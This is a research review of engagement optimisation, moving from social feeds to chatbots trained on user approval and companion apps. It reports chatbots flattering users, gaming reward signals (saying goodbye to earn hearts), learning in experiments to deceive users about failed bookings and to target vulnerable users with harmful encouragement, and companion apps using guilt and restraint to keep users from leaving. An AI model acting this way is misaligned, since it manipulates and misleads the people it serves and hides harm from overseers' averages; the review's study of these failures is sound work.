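The interface can change moreishness even when the content stays the same. In the model, autoplay raises *p*, and infinite scroll can too, because both remove a pause in which the considered part could decide to stop. A suggested break lowers *p*, because few people feel an impulse to keep looking at a message that proposes a rest. It lets people who were watching only out of momentum leave, while those who want more videos will dismiss it.

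Adding a break or autoplay to a feed also tests the content. If many users leave as soon as a break appears, they probably hadn't wanted to be there. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science lessons, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching.

Switching off autoplay and letting people choose the next video gives them back some control, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that each thumbnail on the screen is another chance to trigger an impulse. If each thumbnail has an independent 10% chance of triggering one, a menu of ten has about a 65% chance. A long menu may therefore lead users to watch more than they would have chosen to, even though it seems to give them more freedom.

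All these features influence how a session continues. Videos embedded in other websites and apps influence how it begins, because people come across them without having decided to visit the platform. Notifications can also start a session, as when a phone buzzes during dinner and its owner opens an app they weren't thinking about. The content of the notification matters a good deal, since a message from a sister is often worth the interruption and a suggested post seldom is.

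### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter that tested whether a real feed departs from what its users want. The researchers recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed. An overlay hid the page so that participants could not read the tweets early.

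Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they described the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, so the chronological set serves as a baseline. It shows roughly what people would see based on their choice of accounts alone, and the difference between the two sets shows what the algorithm adds.

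The tweets chosen by the algorithm differed most from the chronological ones in anger. They expressed 0.47 standard deviations more of it, and 0.75 more among political tweets alone. The standard deviations are based on the variation among the chronological tweets. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side, but they also felt happier (by 0.12). The algorithm favoured tweets that provoked strong feelings, including some pleasant ones.

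Users preferred the algorithm's selection overall by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological ones. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. So the ranking increased use but barely increased satisfaction, and it lowered satisfaction with political tweets. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict this pattern for moreish content. The pattern doesn't prove that impulse was the cause, because survey respondents may present themselves as more high-minded than they are.

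Ranking a feed by the survey answers would also have a drawback. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty tweets for each person, putting the ones that person said they wanted at the top. Anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's own side dropped, while hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same.

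The audit covers one moment on one platform, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. It also recorded participants' reactions immediately after each tweet, and those reactions may fade. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues, who changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

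Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer audit of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers compared each person's values with the posts in their For You feed and in their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they had chosen. Posts that clashed with a person's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them. People may still want to read posts whose values they dislike, since many want to know what their opponents are arguing, so Milli and colleagues' question about what people wanted to see is the more direct test. The newer study adds a likely reason for that test's result, which is that people often reply to what annoys them.

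### Paying people to use less

Audits show what a feed selects, but not how much of their use people would rather do without. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that addressed this question. The paper defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today makes you use more of it later, and self-control problems, in which you use more than you planned.

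In 2020 the three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit, they spent three weeks paying a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour it cut from its use. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

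To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Use was optional and unpaid, yet 89% set limits, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which people who always follow their own plans would have no reason to do.

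The researchers then put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The experiment changed people's incentives and gave them a tool but left the feeds alone, so the 31% is not an estimate of how much use engagement-optimised ranking causes. Some people would surely overuse a chronological feed or a news website. However, the experiment took place before short-video feeds had spread across most platforms, so today's figure could be higher. The participants had answered Facebook advertisements and were not typical of Americans. Reweighting the sample to match the national population raised the estimated effect of self-control problems.

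How a limit on app use works may matter as much as whether there is one. In one study, some participants could override their limits at once, others could extend them only after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend them at all. The wait is based on the idea that temptation may pass in a couple of minutes, while a real need to use the app will not. Users can still dismiss most of the limits built into phones immediately.

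Using less made people only slightly better off. The payments raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and the time limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from people reporting better concentration and less distraction. Neither group showed a significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Studies in which people stop using a platform altogether have found similarly small effects. In earlier work by Allcott and other researchers, four weeks without Facebook raised a wellbeing index by 0.09 standard deviations, and five additional weeks without either Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05.

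These modest gains suggest that most adults benefit from social media, including some who spend too much time on it. The economists put the cost of self-control problems to Americans at about $20 billion a year, which is less than the estimates they cite of the value a single large platform gives its American users, between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people who overuse social media but still benefit from it would be in one of the middle rows of the table, where unwanted viewing has reduced the benefit without eliminating it.

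### Users who wish the platform away

People sometimes use a product they would rather be without because everyone else uses it, and not only because they have weak self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Product market traps in social media*. In an experiment, they asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told the students that they would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to those whose answers showed they would accept it.

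University students wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while their fellow students stayed. Economists would usually infer that the platforms are worth a good deal to their users. The amounts fell to $39 and $37 when students were told that the researchers would also ask the other participants at their university to leave. To have all the participants at their university leave together, themselves included, the average TikTok user was willing to pay $24 and the average Instagram user $6.

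The answers are consistent if people find being the only one without the app worse than nobody having it. Among users who wanted a platform gone but stayed on it, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. People who didn't use the platforms wanted them gone even more, and 83% of those who weren't on TikTok would have paid something towards getting rid of it. When students were asked the same questions about Maps, an app with no social side, only 5% said they would prefer a world without it.

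The share of users who feel trapped depends on what they are asked. Judging by what they would pay, 60% of TikTok users would have been better off if the app had vanished from campus for a month, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Part of the gap may arise because a month off TikTok with one's classmates is different from a world without it. The students also don't represent older adults or children. The experiment is strong evidence that many active users can wish a product didn't exist, but its estimates of how many are much less certain.

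AI-generated videos may weaken this social pressure. Allcott and colleagues suggest that they could make a platform's value depend less on how many other people contribute to it, and someone who skips a feed of generated clips misses no news of friends. But the impulse to continue could become stronger, because a ranking system connected to a video generator could generate new variations on whatever had held a viewer's attention. Kleinberg and colleagues liken today's platforms, with their immense choice of content, to a host who can bioengineer chips to maximise how many a guest eats, and a feed that made its own videos would fit the comparison even better. This is a prediction from theory, which a trial could test by randomly assigning people to a generated feed or an ordinary one and then asking how much of their viewing they regretted.

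### Short videos and sustained attention

Many people suspect that short videos have damaged their ability to concentrate on anything longer. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus*, a 2025 review by Nguyen, Walters and colleagues in *Psychological Bulletin*, is the usual starting point for the research. It covered 71 studies with 98,299 participants, as Mathur reports in *Business Standard*. People who watched more short videos tended to do worse on measures of cognition. The news site Silicon Canals describes the overall correlation as moderate and says the links were strongest for attention and self-control.

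A moderate correlation leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. If the correlation were 0.3, for example, differences in viewing would statistically account for 9% of the variation in attention, and other factors would account for the remaining 91%.

The correlation also doesn't show whether short videos harm attention. People who find it hard to concentrate may simply prefer a 20-second clip to a two-hour film, in which case a survey would find the worst attention among the heaviest viewers even if the videos had no effect. The ranking system could strengthen this pattern by showing more short videos to distractible viewers who abandon long ones halfway through. A third factor, such as poor sleep, could also cause both late-night scrolling and trouble concentrating the next day.

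Many of the studies in the review measured viewing and attention only once, according to esanum's *TikTok and Co*, and the review calls for more experiments and more research that follows people over time. That research would help to show whether heavy viewing comes before or after a decline in attention. Even then, something the researchers hadn't measured, such as a stressful new job, could have caused both the viewing and the later decline.

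A convincing experiment would randomly assign some regular viewers to give up short videos for several weeks, then give everyone a demanding concentration test with their phones out of the room. Ideally, another group would spend the same amount of time watching longer videos instead. Otherwise, an improvement might come from less screen time rather than from the length of the videos.

Allcott and colleagues' experiment did use random assignment, and its participants reported better concentration when they used their phones less. But they were rating themselves, they knew they had cut down, and the reduction covered everything from Facebook to web browsing. Their answers also fit two different explanations. Scrolling less may have restored some capacity for attention that the apps had reduced, or that capacity may have been intact all along and people got more done because they picked up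 their phones less often. If the second, simpler explanation is right, putting the phone in another room should help at once, whereas a reduced capacity would presumably take time to recover.

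## How chatbots are trained on users' approval and return visits

A feed's operator predicts what a user will do with each post and ranks the posts accordingly. Chatbot developers can make the same kind of prediction about replies. They record whether users like a reply, answer it or come back later, and train a reward model to predict one of these responses. They then use the reward model's scores to pick replies or to retrain the chatbot to write more of the replies that score well.

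### From a thumbs-up to a trained chatbot

The training signal might be a thumbs-up, a heart, another message within ten minutes or a visit the next day. Most replies get no explicit reaction, which is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying a reply as evidence both that the user liked it and that they took the trouble to act. Suppose 60% of users like an answer and one in 20 of those copies it. The company records a copy from 3% of users and nothing from the other 97%, more than half of whom liked the answer. A reward model that treated the lack of a copy as dislike would favour replies that people have a reason to copy, such as recipes, over a good reply to someone describing their day.

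A reward model is usually a language model that engineers have altered to produce a score instead of text. They show it many conversations, along with a record of whether the user approved of the last reply or later returned, and adjust it until its predictions fit the records. Companies also train reward models on the judgements of paid annotators, who read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Training a chatbot on such judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

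The simplest way to use the reward model's scores is best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot drafts several replies and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the chatbot. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Suppose someone has sold six candles to friends and tells a chatbot that this proves they can quit their job and live on candle sales. The table shows four possible replies, with invented numbers.

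| Reply | Reward score | Chance before training | After moderate training | After strong training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Six sales to friends don't show that you could live on this." | 1 | 40% | 23% | 6% |
| "Keep the job and try a market stall on Saturdays." | 1.5 | 30% | 29% | 12% |
| "I can't advise you on careers." | 0 | 20% | 4% | under 1% |
| "You're a born entrepreneur. Go for it!" | 3 | 10% | 43% | 81% |

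Best-of-four selection sends the user the flattering reply whenever it is among the chatbot's four drafts. If each draft has a 10% chance of being flattering, this happens about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). With 16 drafts, that rises to 81%.

The last two columns come from a formula for an idealised version of reinforcement learning, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study flattery:

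new chance of a reply ∝ old chance × e^(*β* × score)

Here *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. In the table, it is 1 for moderate training and 2 for strong training. If users had preferred the blunt first reply, the same procedure would have made the chatbot blunter.

### Chai's choice of labels

Irvine and colleagues at Chai published an early open example of the method in 2023. Their chatbot was based on GPT-J, a fairly small language model, which they had trained further on novels because ordinary conversation data made its replies bland. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies and an even smaller reward model picked one. Chai generated the reward model's training labels automatically from users' behaviour, so it didn't need annotators.

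The researchers measured retention by randomly assigning new users to different versions of a chatbot, with at least 10,000 people in each group, and following them for 30 days. They compared three reward models against a chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
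| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The study's two best-known results, conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher, come from different tests. The version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 percentage points either way, so retention may not really differ between the last two rows, but it is probably lower in the first.

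The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring users back. Avoiding replies that annoyed users seems to have mattered more, which gives some support to the companies' argument that people return to what they like. The results for user ratings were consistent with this. A reward model trained to predict whether a reply would get at least two stars out of four lengthened conversations by 8.7%, while one trained to predict four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which is within its margin of error. Four-star ratings carried little information because users gave them to 84% of the replies they rated.

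Chai could have lengthened conversations by a further 13.6% by drafting 16 replies instead of four, although the paper is unfinished in places and has an "X" where the margin of error should be. But each doubling of the number of drafts doubles the computing required, and an added delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%. Using ten times as much data improved the results more than twice as much as making the reward model ten times larger, so a company with many users has an advantage that a rival can't easily buy.

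### Training on hearts

Chai used its reward model only to choose between drafts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta retrained a chatbot on the hearts that users of its Meta AI assistant can attach to a reply.

The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to longer-term satisfaction. Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, but Meta has so many users that this was enough. Hearts also predicted retention better than thumbs-up did. When the share of chatbot replies that a new user gave a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already enjoy a chatbot may be more likely both to send hearts and to return.

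Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples and combined it with separate models for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight users' heart reactions received.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
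| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 replies with a heart per 100,000. It came with a 16% drop in helpfulness, as scored by the reward model trained on annotators' judgements. Safety also fell slightly. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model for hearts distinguished poorly between true and false replies, so the researchers thought it useful only for tone and style.

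The last column shows reward hacking, scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to represent. Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily trained version therefore said goodbye to users who weren't leaving. In one example, the version with the smaller weight on hearts answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

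Some versions of the chatbot trained on users' approval tended to end conversations early, so this kind of training doesn't necessarily prolong use. Han and colleagues measured heart reactions in their live test and left training on retention for future work.

### Flattery as a by-product

The developers in the candle example trained for approval, not flattery, but the flattering reply had the highest predicted approval. Chai, by contrast, chose its labels to make people talk longer and come back. A company that doesn't care how long people stay can still end up with a flattering chatbot if its raters prefer agreement.

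Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models have this preference, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. With best-of-N selection, the chatbot agreed with the user's mistake more often on those questions as the number of drafts grew, and less often on the others. Training on approval can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

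Raters may favour replies that agree with a user's mistake because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when users rate replies to their own messages, as they do when they press thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing flattery, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a user's false belief. In the candle example with moderate training, a penalty of about 1.93 would keep the flattering reply at its original 10%, and the market-stall reply would still gain on the other two. To apply this penalty, developers would need software that reliably recognises such replies. That is difficult because people often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and a chatbot under training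 may find replies that the software misjudges.

### Simulated users and targeted manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports laboratory results more serious than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. They used other language models to simulate users and their feedback, then repeatedly retrained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

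| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user longs to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again | Encourage it |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
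| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded such behaviour. This was especially unrealistic for therapy, where many real people would value a difficult truth, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they made their own decisions. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and suitable advice to nearly everyone else. It could earn the highest total reward only by treating the two groups differently, and any consistent clue was enough for it to tell them apart. The result held even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

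This harm would barely show up in an average over all users. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and in the 2% experiment the difference disappeared.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell, but the model's scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success and left it steering people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

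The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show that any company's chatbot behaves this way. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected harmful behaviour and instructed the simulated users to reward it. They describe the advice setting as unrealistic, because a user who took the harmful action always had a good experience and then rated the chatbot well. Nobody knows what share of real users would give such feedback. The models were also small, although the problem appeared in Google models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the first model. The researchers ran no trial with real people, partly because it would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

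### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update is the best-documented case of training on approval going wrong in a widely used product. OpenAI published two explanations of how it trained and released the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the company's internal decisions in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

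Engineers built many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They were testing a new training signal from thumbs ratings, along with better memory and fresher data. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A team member told the newspaper that HH had seemed off because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated language. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH anyway, over 24 and 25 April.

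Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of ChatGPT, which took about 24 hours. That version, a March update known as GG, was also one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

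OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer explanation on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift and that memory had sometimes made the effects worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that the company had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. These explanations are compatible, but none compares the update with a version that left out the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

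OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its explanation suggests.

Nothing in these accounts indicates that anyone at OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flatter people, and the company's published principles for model behaviour already discouraged flattery. The flattery looks like a by-product of training on users' approval. OpenAI considered return visits later, when it was choosing which version to release. Choosing among a few finished chatbots partly by how often people come back is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. This optimises for return visits much more weakly than training on them directly, but it can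 still favour a flattering version if flattery brings people back.

### What companies have disclosed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it was revising how it uses feedback, to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025 it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", which leaves open whether thumbs ratings still count towards the reward. The sentence quoted in a Tom's Guide article that month does not say that OpenAI had previously trained ChatGPT for time spent, although the headline, *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*, implied that it had.

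Meta has disclosed far more about a product it openly optimises for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight versions followed the public launch in July 2024, and seven of those increased use in week-long A/B tests. The best results were an 8.8% rise in "breadth", which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and a 19.4% rise in "depth", the amount of use among people who used them at all.

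The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It used these models only to help select good replies for training, because Nie and colleagues judged them unsuitable for reinforcement learning. One reason was that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. The researchers compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also seldom reward a clarifying question, even if it leads to a better answer, so the thumbs-up model scored long-winded replies higher. Some kinds of conversation also attract more positive reactions than others, so a model could predict a thumbs-up by detecting romantic role-play, for example, regardless of the quality of the reply.

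Using annotators didn't prevent reward hacking. For the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot, the reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. In the live test, however, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The chatbot also started to overuse emojis. Meta now treats any figure above 65% as a warning that the chatbot has learned to write replies that score well with the reward model rather than replies that please users.

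A company can deliberately optimise a chatbot for use without making it flatter people. Meta gained 1.7% in breadth by letting users ask the characters for pictures. Over the first eight versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, which most users would surely count as an improvement. There were drawbacks, though, as the seventh version scored 50.5% on a hard maths test, compared with 68% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size.

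Meta also monitored the tone of the replies. The share with positive sentiment rose from about 45% in the first version to 60% in the last. Nie and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it may be if earlier versions were needlessly gloomy or preachy. But a sentiment score doesn't show whether the positive tone was warranted, and the flattering reply to the candle seller would have counted as positive too. Meta noticed the problem with its twelfth version partly because use fell, and it would not have had that warning if a version had flattered people and increased use.

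## Conversation and interface features that delay leaving

A company can lengthen conversations without retraining its chatbot by adding features that delay the end of a session or start a new one. Feeds do this with autoplay and notifications. For chatbots, the best evidence concerns how companions reply when someone says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined these replies in commercial apps and then tested them in experiments.

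### From closing questions to paid intimacy

Many chatbot replies end with a question or an offer. An offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list can save the user some effort. A teaser hints at something the reply could have included, so the user has to send another message to get it. *Asking Forever* (2026) makes a similar distinction by defining "turn amplification" as a conversation that continues after the chatbot should have fully answered the original question. A long conversation about a hard problem therefore doesn't count.

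After many users complained, OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was cutting back on teasers such as "you'll never believe" at the end of GPT-5.3 Instant's replies, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*. Such endings may come from a company's system prompt rather than a model's training. *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon*, a blog post about a small test, reports that Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude models never produced engagement bait when they answered general requests without a system prompt, although two of the Gemini models offered to do extra work in 6–7% of replies. Neither OpenAI's change nor this test shows how much longer teasers keep people talking.

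An AI companion that messages users first can start a session they hadn't planned, and its message seems to come from someone who misses them. The journalist Lila Shroff clicked through the profiles of 20 AI characters on Instagram, and all 20 then sent a message, according to an extract in NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers*. One wrote, "Hey, babe. Miss me?" Shroff's account is good evidence that companies do this, but it doesn't show how many people reply.

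Streaks count consecutive days of use and return to zero after a missed day, so a user loses more by missing a day the longer the streak has lasted. The Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996, had a harsher penalty, since its digital creature died if the owner neglected it. The argument that streaks would keep people using chatbots is based largely on such comparisons.

The evidence on rewards is also indirect. Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* that Karen Shen and Dongwook Yun inspected the interfaces of eight chatbots. They compared the unpredictable quality of replies to a slot machine's payouts, and the word-by-word display of text to the machine's graphics. They matched what they saw with earlier research on addiction, which can suggest causes but can't show that these features make anyone stay. Word-by-word display also lets people start reading before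 the model has finished.

Memory improves conversation because users don't have to repeat details about their lives, such as who is in their family. It also gives an AI companion details it can use to claim that the relationship is permanent. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google's Gemini 3 Flash telling a simulated widower that he was now "a permanent part" of how it understood good craftsmanship. This was untrue, because a model doesn't change as people talk to it. To test whether memory itself delays leaving, researchers could randomly assign people to otherwise identical companions with or without memory, then compare how many in each group stop using them.

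*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) describes an experiment with four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. More human-like designs made people see the chatbot as more human, but the effects on engagement and trust differed between countries. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, text was generally more emotionally engaging than voice, according to Iyer.

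Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient also preceded longer conversations. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be the most likely to turn it romantic.

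Some companion apps are free at first and charge for intimacy later, when the user may be paying to keep a bond they already have. In Future of Life Institute's *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design (with Claire Boine)*, legal scholar Claire Boine argues that this pricing can foster dependency. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, users described reactions resembling grief. Their distress is evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show that charging for a feature makes people more attached to it.

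### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 common expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a farewell in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellbeing companion. The rate was 11.8% in 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Most people left without saying goodbye, but farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of some of the longest. Part of that increase may be because longer conversations contain more text in which the search can find a match.

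The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and sent a prepared farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran this exchange 200 times on each app, and two people classified the 1,200 replies. The paper's abstract calls these simulated farewells "real farewells".

| App | Share of replies classed as manipulative |
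|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline rate of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to about 31%. De Freitas and colleagues included Flourish as a contrast because it focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, and they expected it not to use such tactics. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay, but it doesn't show that commercial motives explain the other apps' replies, since Flourish differs from them in other ways too.

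The differences among the commercial apps don't closely follow their business models. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates and Chai had the lowest, even though Chai's researchers had openly described training for longer conversations and retention.

Manipulative replies used six tactics. The researchers tested five of these tactics on people in a later experiment. In another experiment, they asked people how a manipulative reply would affect their wish to stop using an app.

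| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Average seconds spent after the goodbye | Wish to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
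| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as before | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Neutral reply, for comparison | A polite or plain sign-off | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |

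The shares in the audit add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

Nobody outside the companies knows what caused the replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for them, training for engagement produced them, or they emerged by accident. Role-play could also have produced some of them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover might grab a departing user by the arm without any instruction from the company. The audit was done before late May 2025, so the apps may behave differently now.

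### What kept people talking

More than 3,300 Americans took part in the three experiments. In the first, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to send one of three farewells, and Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of the five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

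All five tactics made people stay longer and send more messages and words. The well-known 14-fold increase refers to messages sent by the fear-of-missing-out group, which averaged 3.60, compared with 0.23 for the neutral reply. The multiple is large partly because hardly anyone answered the neutral goodbye. The fear-of-missing-out group also stayed an average of 82 seconds longer.

To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger helped explain why all five tactics produced more messages and words, but not why people stayed longer, which suggests that angry people complained in short bursts. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increases.

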